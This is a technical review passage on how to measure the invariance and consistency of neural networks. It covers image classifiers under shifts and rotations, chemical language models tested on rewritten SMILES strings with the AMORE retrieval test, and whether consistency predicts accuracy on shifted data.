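A network that predicts 80 °C for every substance has a coefficient of variation of zero. To detect such a network, the tester can divide the typical spread of predictions across spellings of one molecule by the spread across different molecules. For the constant network this ratio is 0/0, which is undefined, so the tester can at least see that something is wrong.

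### Scores that need the right answers

Some researchers measure invariance by the accuracy drop, the accuracy on the originals minus that on the copies. This needs labels, and it can miss inconsistency because errors the transformation introduces offset errors it removes.

*TIVS* (2026), for example, tests models that convert a picture into a series of tokens and then answer questions about it. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the model scored 78.1% both with the tokens in their usual order and with them shuffled, but shuffling changed four of its answers. Because the score stayed the same and each question has only two possible answers, two must have gone from right to wrong and two from wrong to right.

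In a larger run with 192 questions, the two measures ranked transformations differently. Shuffling lowered accuracy by 0.17 percentage points and changed 4.69% of the answers, while storing the tokens at 8-bit precision lowered accuracy by 0.52 points but changed 3.65%. These differences amount to one or two questions, so the order could easily reverse in another sample. At 4 bits, accuracy fell by 30.2 points and half the answers changed. If all the changed answers were yes or no, the model lost 77 correct answers and gained 19.

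If a transformation preserves labels, the accuracy drop cannot exceed 1 − C, because whether the network is right about an input can change only if its prediction changes. Deng and colleagues consider the drop useful for studying one model but of limited use for comparing several. A network that was already guessing, for example, would show no drop.

Rosenberg, Gat and colleagues (2021), in *Are VQA Systems RAD?*, use labels differently. Their subject is visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about a picture. RAD, short for Robustness to Augmented Data, is the share of correctly answered original questions for which the system also answers the modified question correctly. If J(D) is the set of original questions that the system gets right and J(D′) the set whose modified versions it gets right, then

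RAD(D, D′) = |J(D) ∩ J(D′)| / |J(D)|.

Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 original questions correctly, 60 of the 100 modified versions, and both versions of 50 questions. RAD is 50/80, or 0.625. Rosenberg and colleagues also compute the score in the reverse direction, because one version of a question may be harder than the other. The reverse score here is 50/60, or 0.83. RAD runs from 0 to 1 and is undefined for a system with no correct answers. If success on a modified question were unrelated to success on the original, RAD would equal the accuracy on the modified questions, which is 0.60 in this example. A score of 0.625 is barely above this chance level, so it is hardly evidence of consistency.

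Their modifications deliberately change the answer. For example, "What color is the vehicle?", with the answer "red", becomes "Is the color of the vehicle red?", with the answer "yes". Of the three systems that Rosenberg and colleagues trained on one data set, CSS had the highest accuracy, 58.5%, but its RAD on these colour questions was 0.9%. RUBi had the lowest accuracy, 46.7%, but its RAD was 64.9%. Random guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so CSS was probably not answering "yes" or "no". Rosenberg and colleagues show one system answering "green" when asked whether a blender is yellow. On questions reworded without changing the answer, CSS had a RAD of 68.9%.

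### G-EED and insensitive networks

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, set out to measure invariance separately from accuracy. Their metric, G-empirical equivariance deviation or G-EED, requires transformations that form a group G. This means that applying two of them in a row must be the same as applying another one in the set, and that each must have one that undoes it. The eight rotations by multiples of 45° qualify. For a set of inputs D,

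G-EED = (1 / |D||G|) Σ_x Σ_g m(f(gx), g f̂(x)),

where g is a transformation and m is any suitable distance. To test for invariance, f̂(x) is the network's average output over all the transformed versions of x, and applying g to it changes nothing. To test for equivariance when every transformation should change the output, f̂(x) is simply f(x), and the formula compares the output for the rotated input with the rotated output for the original. With an ordinary distance, zero means perfect invariance or equivariance, and larger values mean less of it.

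For classifiers, Kvinge and colleagues use the KL divergence as m. Suppose a network gives "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 for the four quarter turns of a picture, and gives the remaining probability to "cat". The average probability of "dog" is 0.8. The KL divergence from the average prediction is 0.037 for each of the first three outputs and 0.223 for the last, so the score is their mean, 0.083. If the group contains only the identity and a mirror flip, the score equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence and so has the same weakness on flat outputs.

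Kvinge and colleagues compared networks trained to read digits with untrained networks, which had random weights. The untrained networks' final probabilities were far more invariant to rotation, even compared with those of networks designed for rotated images. The researchers suspect that an untrained network is insensitive to its input. They accept this result because they want to measure only invariance. Deng and colleagues want a score that rises with useful predictions, so EI would give an untrained network a low score because its confidence is low.

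A version of G-EED for a network's internal layers corrects for insensitivity by dividing by the average distance between representations of different inputs. This serves roughly the same purpose as subtracting C₀ from agreement, since both compare versions of one input with unrelated inputs. The untrained networks were the least invariant on the layer version of G-EED.

G-EED applies only to changes that form a group, which rules out replacing the background of a photograph, for example. Kvinge and colleagues also exclude changes of scale.

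### How many copies and how many inputs

The majority share depends on the number of copies. Consider a two-class model that chooses each answer by a fair coin flip. Its majority share would approach 0.5 as the number of copies grew, but a small number of flips often splits unevenly, which raises the average. The average is 0.75 with two copies, about 0.62 with ten, and about 0.54 with a hundred. Scores based on different numbers of copies are therefore not comparable, and a score of 0.65 from ten copies is close to the average for random guessing. Pairwise agreement does not have this bias, and for the same model it averages 0.5 however many copies the tester makes.

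Extra copies of an input improve the estimate for that input but do not replace extra inputs. For N independent inputs with one copy each, the standard error of C is √(C(1 − C)/N). In *TIVS*, four of 64 answers changed, a rate of 6% with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5% to 15%. The interval should be wider if several questions concern the same picture, because their answers may change together. The larger run averages six questions per picture, and *TIVS* treats each picture as a cluster when computing intervals for that run's changes in accuracy.

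Many language models choose their words partly at random, which adds another source of variation. A model that answers "yes" with probability 0.9 on every call, whatever the wording, will give matching answers to a question and its rewording only 82% of the time, the same rate as when the identical question is repeated. The error bound holds whether the disagreement comes from the rewording or from this randomness, and the tester can see how much comes from the rewording by running each original question twice.

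### Average and worst case

Average consistency is the share of all copies whose prediction matches the original's, and it matters to a user who submits one version of an input. Worst-case consistency is the share of inputs for which every copy's prediction matches. It matters more to a user who faces an adversary or will meet the same object in many positions.

Average and worst-case consistency can differ greatly. Suppose a tester makes ten copies of each input, and each copy has an independent 5% chance of flipping the prediction. Average consistency is 95%, but worst-case consistency is only about 60%, because the chance that none of the ten copies flips the prediction is 0.95¹⁰. With the same average, worst-case consistency would be 95% if the flips all fell on the same 5% of inputs, and 50% if they were spread as widely as possible, with a single flip on every second input.

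Adding transformed copies can lower a worst-case score but never raise it. If each copy independently had a 5% chance of flipping the prediction, fewer than 1% of inputs would keep the same prediction across a hundred copies. A worst-case score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the number and range of transformations. The score expected from chance is also lower, because a program that guesses randomly among ten classes is right on about 10% of single images but almost never on all of several hundred versions of an image.

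### Small shifts and rotations of images

Azulay and Weiss tested six image classifiers on 1,000 photographs, moving or resizing each picture by one pixel. When they cut a square from the photograph and shifted the square by one pixel, the networks from one software package changed their top prediction about 6% of the time. When they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the same networks changed their top prediction 18 to 20% of the time. The rate approached 30% for some combinations of network and set-up. They set the one-pixel change in advance and did not search for a shift that would fool the network, so these figures are closer to an average than to a worst case.

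Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the probability of the original top class changed, because flips like these could be harmless if the top classes were nearly tied. For the shrunken pictures, the average change was between 0.06 and 0.09 in the networks from that package. This average includes all the pictures for which the probability barely changed, so some individual changes must have been large.

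The result was surprising because these networks are convolutional. They apply the same small filters at every position, and many people assumed that this made them unaffected by shifts. But to save computation, many layers keep their results only at every second position or so. If a filter responds strongly at only one position, that response can be lost because the layer doesn't keep it. Exact invariance then holds only for shifts by a multiple of the total spacing between kept positions. In one of the tested networks this spacing is 60 pixels in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 qualifies. According to Azulay and Weiss, Richard Zhang confirmed in 2019 that invariance holds for such shifts.

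In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues compared random and worst-case changes, using rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width or height. Random changes lowered accuracy by up to 30%. For the worst case, they tried every combination of 31 angles and 25 shifts, 775 versions in all, and counted a picture as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. Even this search requires only the network's outputs, not access to its internals. Under this test, accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on handwritten digits, from 93% to 3% on small photographs in ten classes, and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

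A grid can miss transformations between its points that fool the network. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) tested a finer grid of 7,500 transformations, and accuracy fell only slightly further. This suggests that nearby transformations tend to fool a network together. If failures were independent, trying ten times as many transformations would have lowered accuracy much more.

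A worst-case search is also very sensitive to invalid copies, because it keeps any copy on which the network fails. If each of a picture's 775 copies had an independent 0.1% chance of no longer matching the picture's label, for example because a small object was pushed out of the frame, 54% of pictures would have at least one invalid copy. The allowance δ for changed answers has to cover all of these pictures, so the tester needs to inspect the failures that the search selects.

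More recent image classifiers still show the gap. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) tested two standard vision transformers, a newer kind of network that divides the picture into patches. Pixels shifted off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge, so no part of the picture was lost. The larger model, XCiT-Small, classified 82.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly and kept its prediction under a random whole-pixel shift 91.4% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 70.9% when an adversary could choose the worst shift from a grid. The smaller model had an accuracy of 70.4%, a consistency of 83.7% and a worst-case accuracy of 50.9%. If each shift changed predictions independently, ten shifts would leave only 41% of XCiT-Small's predictions unchanged. Its accuracy fell much less than that, which implies that the changes are concentrated in a minority of pictures.

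Models that answer questions about images have the same problem. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) shows a model changing its answer when the picture moves two pixels to the left, and again at other small offsets. Near-ties don't explain these changes, because the probabilities swing widely rather than staying around 50%. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) reports that such models recognised objects more accurately near the edges of a picture than in the centre. Some models also tended to answer "left" when asked which way an arrow pointed. Such a model would look consistent if a test only moved the arrow around the picture, but turning the arrow would reveal the fault.

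## Comparing internal representations of rewritten molecules

A consistency score based on predictions requires a network that already makes useful predictions, and many chemical language models do not at first. Their developers train them on large collections of SMILES strings, for example to fill in hidden symbols, and users later train them further for a task such as predicting solubility. Before that second stage, researchers can test a model by comparing its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses internally to represent inputs. If the embeddings reflect the molecule and not just the string, two SMILES strings for toluene should have almost the same embedding.

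Judging whether two representations are almost the same requires a standard of comparison, because a distance of 3 may be large in one model and negligible in another. *Lost in Translation* (Ganeeva, Sakhovskiy and colleagues, 2024) uses other molecules as the standard. Its test, Augmented Molecular Retrieval (AMORE), checks whether a molecule's representation is closer to that of its own rewritten copy than to those of all the other molecules' copies. In October 2025, Ganeeva and colleagues published an extended version that adds one more model and a fifth rewriting, random atom order.

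### How AMORE works

The tester starts with n strings x₁ to xₙ and rewrites each in the same way to get x′₁ to x′ₙ. The model turns every string into one vector per token, and the average of these vectors is the string's embedding, e(x). Averaging gives all embeddings the same length, however long the strings are. For each original, the tester measures the distance to all n rewritten embeddings and picks the nearest. The model scores a hit on molecule i if the nearest one is its own copy, that is, if

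argmin_j ‖e(x_i) − e(x′_j)‖ = i.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of molecules whose own copy is the nearest, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose own copy is among the five nearest. The test needs no labels or predictions, but it needs access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give for commercial models.

To score well on AMORE, a model must embed each molecule closer to its own rewritten copy than to the copies of other molecules. If a model gives every string the same embedding, all n copies are equally near, and picking one at random succeeds once in n attempts, or 0.03% of the time for 3,300 molecules. The same model would have perfect consistency under a score that only compares predictions.

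A low AMORE score doesn't prove that the model's embeddings have lost the information that distinguishes the molecules, because a miss can have more than one cause. Suppose embeddings were single numbers, with three molecules at 0, 1 and 2, and rewriting the molecules added 3 to each, putting the copies at 3, 4 and 5. The copy at 3 is the nearest to all three originals, so the model gets one hit out of three. Yet the copies are in the same order and equally far apart, and subtracting 3 from each would restore every match.

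The result also depends on the distance measure and the layer tested. For one model and randomly ordered strings, Ganeeva and colleagues found a top-1 accuracy of 51.2% with Euclidean distance, 47.9% with cosine similarity (which compares only the directions of two vectors), and 13.8% with the inner product. One model's score dropped sharply at its twelfth decoder layer for three of four rewritings, and no layer of any model was robust to all four.

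### Varied molecules and isomers

Ganeeva and colleagues ran the test on two sets of molecules. The first contains the 3,300 test molecules of ChEBI-20, a varied collection in which each molecule has a written description. The second contains 918 isomers, different molecules that all have the formula C₉H₁₂N₂O.

The isomers test whether a model relies only on atom counts. An embedding that only counted atoms, like the boiling-point model that could not distinguish ethanol from dimethyl ether, would match every ChEBI-20 molecule whose formula is unique in the set. On the 918 isomers, which all have the same counts, it would do no better than chance, about 0.1%. To do better, a model needs to represent how the atoms connect, or at least some feature of the string that correlates with how they connect.

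The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent, first for ChEBI-20 and then for the isomers. Text+Chem T5-standard and MolT5-large were trained on both SMILES and English text. SciFive was trained on general and biomedical text without SMILES, and ZINC-RoBERTa was trained on SMILES alone.

| Model | Ring renumbering | Kekulisation | Canonicalisation | Random order | Explicit hydrogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
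| Text+Chem T5-standard | 96.7 / 80.9 | 76.8 / 42.9 | 63.0 / 36.9 | 46.9 / 15.8 | 5.5 / 0.7 |
| MolT5-large | 98.2 / 81.7 | 59.7 / 35.3 | 46.9 / 29.4 | 23.2 / 7.8 | 2.4 / 1.5 |
| SciFive | 98.5 / 93.1 | 48.2 / 24.6 | 29.7 / 22.0 | 22.6 / 6.6 | 2.6 / 0 |
| ZINC-RoBERTa | 90.6 / 50.8 | 33.1 / 33.1 | 23.3 / 28.8 | 15.9 / 9.5 | 1.0 / 0.7 |
| Graph network | 99.2 / 100 | 92.5 / 80.9 | 92.4 / 80.6 | not tested | 92.4 / 80.9 |

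The graph network works on a molecule's atoms and bonds instead of its string, so its high scores are nearly guaranteed, and Ganeeva and colleagues treat them as an upper limit for the language models. On most rewritings, its score fell from about 92% on ChEBI-20 to 81% on the isomers because the isomers are more alike. Text+Chem T5-standard fell much further on random order, from 46.9% to 15.8%, although the isomer set gave it fewer wrong candidates to choose from. Much of its success on ChEBI-20 probably came from features such as composition and length, which stay roughly the same however a molecule is written.

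Canonicalisation changes the ChEBI-20 strings because they are not in RDKit's canonical form. The original string for the antidepressant duloxetine hydrochloride is `CNCCC(C1=CC=CS1)OC2=CC=CC3=CC=CC=C32.Cl`, and RDKit turns it into `CNCCC(Oc1cccc2ccccc12)c1cccs1.Cl`, which has a different atom order and lower-case aromatic symbols. Kekulisation only reorders this string, which already has alternating single and double bonds. That may be why models are more robust to kekulisation.

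The published results contain two inconsistencies. Ganeeva and colleagues write that no language model exceeded 1% on isomers with explicit hydrogens, but their own table gives MolT5-large 1.5%, or 14 of 918 molecules. They also report a mean reciprocal rank of 72.4% for Text+Chem T5-standard on canonicalised isomers. This measure averages scores of 1 for a copy ranked first, 1/2 for a copy ranked second, and so on, and the model's top-1 and top-5 accuracies allow at most about 55%. The ChEBI-20 table contains the same 72.4%, so this is probably a copying error.

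### Missing chemistry or unfamiliar notation

Every language model failed the test with explicit hydrogens. Ganeeva and colleagues conclude that the models have overfitted to one string format and do not really understand molecules. They consider the test fair because strings with explicit hydrogens are valid and most chemical software reads them. SMILES sometimes requires explicit hydrogens, for example when an atom has an unusual number of bonds or when a hydrogen's position determines the mirror-image form. A model that has learned how many bonds carbon makes should treat `C` at the end of a chain and `[CH3]` as equivalent.

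Alternatively, the models may hardly ever have seen such strings, an explanation Ganeeva and colleagues also accept. They note that training data omit hydrogens wherever possible, and that tokens such as "CH" and "NH" are rare in the original ChEBI-20 strings but common after the rewriting. Writing out the hydrogens also lengthens the average string from 79 to 153 characters. Since the embedding is an average over tokens, the extra brackets and hydrogens could push every copy in a similar direction, like the added 3 in the example above. Switching to cosine similarity raised one model's score only from 5.6% to 9.0%, so changes in vector length explain little of the failure.

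A direct check would be to estimate the average shift that rewriting causes in the representations of some molecules, subtract it from those of other molecules' rewritten copies, and repeat the retrieval. If most copies matched their originals again, the model would have kept the molecules distinct while also representing the notation. If they didn't, there would be stronger evidence that the model had failed to capture the chemistry.

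Putting the atoms in random order provides better evidence than adding hydrogens, because it uses the same kinds of symbols as the original and barely changes the average length (61 tokens instead of 62). Strange tokens therefore can't explain the failures. The best model still missed about half of the ChEBI-20 molecules and more than 80% of the isomers. A model that had worked out the bonds from the string would not depend on the order of the atoms, even if that order was unfamiliar.

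High scores don't prove chemical knowledge either. SciFive had the best result on ring renumbering without any training on SMILES, which is easy to explain because this rewriting changes only about 4% of the tokens. Ganeeva and colleagues measured the size of each rewriting as the number of token edits needed to produce the new string, divided by the number of tokens in the original. The averages were 0.04 for ring renumbering, 0.46 for kekulisation, 0.53 for canonicalisation, 0.65 for random order and 2.23 for hydrogens. On ChEBI-20, the retrieval scores of all twelve language models decrease as the size of the rewriting increases.

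This pattern suggests that the embeddings depend largely on the text. But the size of the edit correlated only weakly with the quality of MolT5's written descriptions of the molecules, at about −0.3 for canonicalisation and close to zero for hydrogens, and MolT5 described some molecules well after a large edit and others poorly after a small one.

### What changes inside a model

AMORE measures how far an embedding moves but not which information in it has changed. Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, investigated this in a version of MolFormer, a model trained only on canonical strings. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that express a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. Their list had 3,072 features, of which at most 128 could be active for any token. Researchers can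 then try to work out what a feature represents from the tokens that activate it.

Some features responded to chemical structure, such as an oxygen with a double bond. Others mainly tracked position. One feature in the first layer became steadily more active on carbon atoms towards the end of the string.

Kenneth and colleagues then took 20,000 molecules and made about 100,000 pairs of a canonical and a non-canonical string. They also made about 300,000 pairs of a valid string and a corrupted one, for instance with a ring digit missing or a bracket reversed. The non-canonical strings disturbed the model more than the corrupted ones, even though the corrupted ones describe no possible molecule. In the early layers, most of the features that changed strongly between canonical and non-canonical strings were position features. From the sixth layer onwards, most were other features, which suggests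 that the disturbance spreads as the model processes the string.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because most corruptions alter a few tokens and leave the others nearly in place, while a new atom order can move almost all of them. The result therefore partly repeats the finding that larger edits move embeddings further. The role of position is more informative. A feature that responds to the first token changes when a molecule's string starts with nitrogen instead of carbon, even though the molecule is the same.

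One feature in the last layer became more active for non-canonical strings and corrupted ones. Kenneth and colleagues think it may detect whether a string is canonical and valid. If so, some of the distance between the representations of two spellings reflects the spelling itself, which the model can encode alongside information about the molecule. The features also contained useful chemical information. With simple linear models, they predicted how the body handles drugs better than MolFormer's own embeddings and standard chemical descriptors did on 16 of 21 tasks. These results come from a single model, and Kenneth and colleagues caution that others may work differently.

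### When embeddings move and predictions don't

In the simplest case, a network computes its prediction from the final embedding e as w · e + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If a rewriting moves the embedding by d, the prediction changes by w · d, which depends on the direction of the movement as well as its size. With w = (1, 0) and b = 0, moving from (2, 0) to (2, 10) changes nothing because the movement is at right angles to w, but moving from (0.1, 0) to (−0.1, 0) turns a positive prediction negative. Identical embeddings guarantee identical predictions, but a hit in AMORE only requires the right copy to be the nearest one, so the predictions can still differ.

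Ganeeva and colleagues also tested predictions, using nine tasks from MoleculeNet, a standard collection of chemical data sets. They trained each model on the original strings and tested it on both the original and rewritten strings. On ESOL, where the task is to predict the logarithm of a compound's solubility in water, ring renumbering raised SciFive's typical error from 0.74 to 1.30. Its predictions must therefore have changed by a root mean square of at least 0.57, which is nearly a factor of four in solubility. Yet SciFive had matched 98.5% of ChEBI-20 molecules under the same rewriting.

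ZINC-RoBERTa, by contrast, had the lowest retrieval score of any language model on canonicalised ChEBI-20 strings (23.3%), but canonicalisation raised its ESOL error only from 0.73 to 0.82. These figures show that a general-purpose model's retrieval score is a poor guide to how stable it will be after further training. They don't isolate the cause, because the two tests use different molecules and the training for ESOL also changed the model's embeddings.

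Explicit hydrogens usually hurt performance more. Ganeeva and colleagues highlight a rise in ESOL error from 0.87 to 7.93, but their full table gives 0.93 to 7.94 for that model, Text+Chem T5-standard. With explicit hydrogens, the other eight language models had errors between 1.4 and 3.1. Text+Chem T5-standard writes its prediction as text, and the test set has only about 113 molecules, so one prediction off by 84 would be enough to produce an error of 7.9. The outlier is therefore weak evidence of how a typical prediction changed.

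A small drop in accuracy can conceal a complete loss of the ability to tell molecules apart. The BACE task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits a particular enzyme. MolT5-base and MolT5-large score exactly 61.84% on all five versions of its test set, which suggests that they give the more common answer for every molecule. PubChemDeBERTa, a model trained on SMILES, falls from 80.3% to 38.16% on the version with hydrogens. Since 38.16% and 61.84% add up to exactly 100%, it has probably started giving the less common answer for every molecule. On another task, predicting activity against HIV, its accuracy falls only from 96.5% to 96.2% with hydrogens. MolT5-base scores the same 96.2% on every version, which again looks like the score for a constant answer, so PubChemDeBERTa may be giving one here too.

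The same problem affects the rankings. Ganeeva and colleagues ranked the models by how many others each one beat across the nine tasks. ZINC-RoBERTa came first and PubChemDeBERTa second on the original strings and on every rewriting except the one that adds hydrogens, with only modest changes further down. With hydrogens added, ZINC-RoBERTa dropped to seventh, while MolT5-base rose from last place to second. But on four of the nine tasks, MolT5-base gave constant answers, so its score was the same for all five versions of the strings. It rose in the ranking because the other models got worse, while its own scores on those four tasks could not fall.

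Retrieval scores correlated more strongly with output quality when models described molecules in words. Ganeeva and colleagues scored each description by its overlap with a reference text and reported a rank correlation above 0.7 between top-1 retrieval and the change in description quality. For Text+Chem T5-standard, one of these overlap scores, ROUGE-2, was 0.48 with renumbered rings, 0.41 after kekulisation, 0.38 after canonicalisation, 0.36 with random order and 0.19 with hydrogens added. The model's retrieval scores fell in the same order.

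That correlation seems to pool several models and rewritings, so much of it may come from every model doing badly with added hydrogens and well with renumbered rings. Within a single rewriting, the 2024 paper found weaker correlations between retrieval and the description scores, about 0.4 for canonicalisation and between 0.3 and 0.6 for kekulisation, based on only four models. On canonicalised strings, for example, MolT5-large wrote slightly better descriptions than Text+Chem T5-standard despite a much lower retrieval score. AMORE is more useful for identifying which rewritings will cause trouble than for choosing between models.

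A wrong description can also score fairly well on text overlap. From four of the five strings for duloxetine hydrochloride, a version of Text+Chem T5 correctly described the compound as an antidepressant but named a different wrong parent compound each time, including the heart drug diltiazem and the cancer drug irinotecan. From the fifth string, which had explicit hydrogens, it gave no medical role and described a salt of a sugar-like alcohol. The description of the original string was already wrong, so rewriting the string mostly replaced one error with another here.

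### Current language models and alternative strings

Testers of commercial language models usually have to compare answers because the embeddings are not available. These models can also reason at length before they answer, so they may work out that two strings are equivalent even if they first represent the strings differently.

*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) tested this ability directly by giving models two randomly ordered SMILES strings for the same molecule and asking which atom in one corresponded to which atom in the other. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, solved none of the 92 questions. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 5% at its lowest reasoning setting, 27% at the middle setting and 50% at the highest. When the two strings started from different atoms but otherwise followed the canonical rules, o3-mini solved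 62% at its highest setting, probably because such strings share longer stretches of text.

The effect of the spelling depended on the task. o3-mini at its highest setting correctly counted the bonds between two marked atoms in 88.9% of questions with canonical strings and 55.6% with random ones, so at least a third of its answers changed. Runcie and colleagues point out that the canonical strings always began with one of the marked atoms, so the model could often infer the distance from the position of the other, a shortcut that fails with random strings.

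When the same model wrote the systematic names of 100 molecules, its accuracy was 29% with canonical strings and 28% with random ones. But it named only 16 molecules correctly from both strings. It got another 13 right only from the canonical string and 12 only from the random one, so its answers differed in substance for at least 25 molecules. Some of these differences may come from randomness in the model's answers. On chemical reactions, the model improved from 25 to 29 correct answers out of 45 with random strings, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 got worse.

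These models date from the first half of 2025. Raja, Morris and Chai (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, tested 16 models, including the small commercial models GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4-Mini counted atoms about equally well from canonical and random strings (81.5% and 82.5% correct). Random strings lowered its score for recognising groups of atoms such as esters from 0.85 to 0.74 out of 1, and that of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 0.82 to 0.61. Newer models still depend on how a molecule is written, though only slightly for some tasks.

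Raja and colleagues also compared SMILES with other notations. InChI, a standard identifier for molecules, includes the chemical formula, and both commercial models counted atoms perfectly with it. CML and MolJSON, which list every atom and bond explicitly, often worked best for tasks that depend on structure, while ordinary chemical names worked best for matching a molecule to a description. Since these notations make different information explicit, a change of answer between them may reflect how much the model has to infer. A change between two SMILES strings that contain the same information in a different order is harder to excuse.

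Specialised training can make a model more dependent on a particular notation. ChemDFM-v2.0 is the general model Qwen2.5-14B with extra training in chemistry. This raised its accuracy at matching SMILES strings to descriptions from 27% to 72%, but lowered its accuracy at counting atoms in InChI strings from 89.5% to 27.5%. Its atom-counting accuracy on canonical SMILES strings fell only from 19.5% to 12.5%, so a test that used only SMILES would not have shown the much larger loss on InChI.

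Errors can also arise when a model writes its answer. Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026), in *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5 to translate 9,201 molecules between notations. It converted 92.3% correctly from SMILES to MolJSON, but only 43.5% from SMILES to chemical names. It must have read most of the SMILES strings correctly, so many of its failures with names came from writing them. If a consistency test asks for the answer in a difficult notation, researchers could therefore mistake errors in writing the output for failures to understand the input. When GPT-5 had to count the bonds between two atoms, which only required it to write a number, it was right 98.5% of the time with MolJSON, 92.2% with SMILES and 82.7% with names.

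For models whose internals were accessible, Raja and colleagues plotted the embeddings of molecules in all nine notations and found that the embeddings clustered by notation. They conclude that the models have no internal representation of a molecule that is independent of how it is written. The clusters alone do not establish this, because each cluster could contain the same arrangement of molecules, shifted by a constant amount. A low AMORE score does not establish it either, for the same reason.

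Raja and colleagues' other experiment on internal representations shows that a model's embeddings may reveal little about its answers. They took the embeddings of 1,000 molecules from the 24th of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers and trained simple linear models to predict molecular properties from them. The linear models did worse with CML than with MolJSON, although both notations list the same atoms and bonds. Yet when prompted with CML, Qwen3-4B counted atoms almost perfectly. For two of the properties, Qwen3-4B's prompted estimates were also much better than those of the linear models, whatever the notation. Raja and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-4B works out such properties while generating its answer instead of storing them in a form that a linear model can extract.

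## Does consistency predict accuracy?

Researchers who compared large numbers of classifiers found that more consistent models are usually more accurate, even on data unlike their training data. The correlation is often strong enough to help choose between models when the new data is unlabelled. But it is only empirical, and on some kinds of data, including chest X-rays, the more consistent models were less accurate.

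### 150 image classifiers

Deng and colleagues tested 150 classifiers, ranging from older convolutional networks to vision transformers. A hundred were trained only on the ImageNet training set, and 50 were also trained on much larger datasets. The test sets were the ImageNet validation set and seven shifted sets: three newly collected versions of the validation set, sketches, artistic renderings, blurred images, and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because the network ResNet-50 misclassified them.

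For each model and test set, Deng and colleagues rotated every picture by 90°, 180° and 270°, calculated EI for each angle and averaged the three results. They report a direct comparison of EI with the Jensen-Shannon divergence on four of the test sets. EI's correlation with accuracy on these sets was between 0.91 and 0.93, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The divergence is a distance, so it should fall as accuracy rises. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.86 on the ordinary validation pictures but weak on the three shifted sets (−0.17, +0.13 and −0.30). Plain agreement, which ignores confidence, also tracked accuracy on shifted data, though less closely than EI.

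Removing the colour from the pictures instead of rotating them gave correlations above 0.84 between consistency and accuracy. The correlation was higher on the artistic renderings (0.94) than on the ordinary validation pictures (0.90). Deng and colleagues point out that renderings differ from photographs partly in colour, so a model that ignores colour has an advantage on them. This suggests that a consistency test predicts accuracy best when its transformation resembles the difference between the training and test pictures.

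They also tested each of six classifiers on many test sets from ImageNet-C, which consists of validation images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. For each classifier, the correlation between EI and accuracy across these sets was above 0.90. A high correlation is easier to get here, because heavier corruption is likely to lower both.

Even with a correlation of 0.93, models typically lie off the line by about 37% of the overall spread in accuracy. If that spread were 10 percentage points, the typical deviation would be nearly 4 points. EI can therefore separate a weak model from a strong one but cannot reliably rank two models whose accuracies differ by a point. These figures are only a rough guide, because Deng and colleagues calculated the correlations on a stretched accuracy scale.

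Fourteen ResNet-50 networks trained with strong augmentation followed the trend on the validation pictures and the renderings but not on ImageNet-A, while three ResNet-50 networks trained on more data followed it on all three. Deng and colleagues call the result an initial observation, and it is hard to judge a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A because its pictures are ones that a ResNet-50 got wrong. They also warn that networks built to be invariant to rotation may not follow the trend for rotation, although such networks might still follow it for colour.

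### Reviews, sentence pairs and small pictures

Ng and colleagues tested how well the majority share among an input's ten copies predicts accuracy, using 3,222 models and more than 100 combinations of training and test data. Some models learned to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews of one kind of product and were tested on reviews of another. Others classified small images or judged whether one sentence follows from another. Ng and colleagues made the copies by methods such as randomly editing an image, replacing words, or translating a text into another language and back.

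*Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance* (Ng, Hulkund and colleagues, 2022) enlarged the study to 4,644 models and added ImageNet classifiers. It used average thresholded confidence (ATC) for comparison, a method from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022). If a model is 80% accurate on labelled data similar to its training data, the tester finds the confidence level that 80% of its predictions on those data exceed, say 0.7. If only 65% of its predictions on new data exceed 0.7, ATC estimates its accuracy there as 65%.

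The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line explains, and Kendall's τ, which measures how closely ranking the models by score matches ranking them by accuracy. A τ of 0 means ranking by score puts the more accurate model first in half of all pairs, and a τ of 0.75 means it does so in 87.5% of pairs. CNN here means a small convolutional network for text, and RoBERTa is a larger language model already trained on a great deal of text.

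| Models and test data | Majority share: R² | τ | ATC: R² | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, ten classes | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Reviews, CNN | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Reviews, RoBERTa | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Sentence pairs, CNN | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet classes, shifted photographs | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
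| ImageNet-A | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

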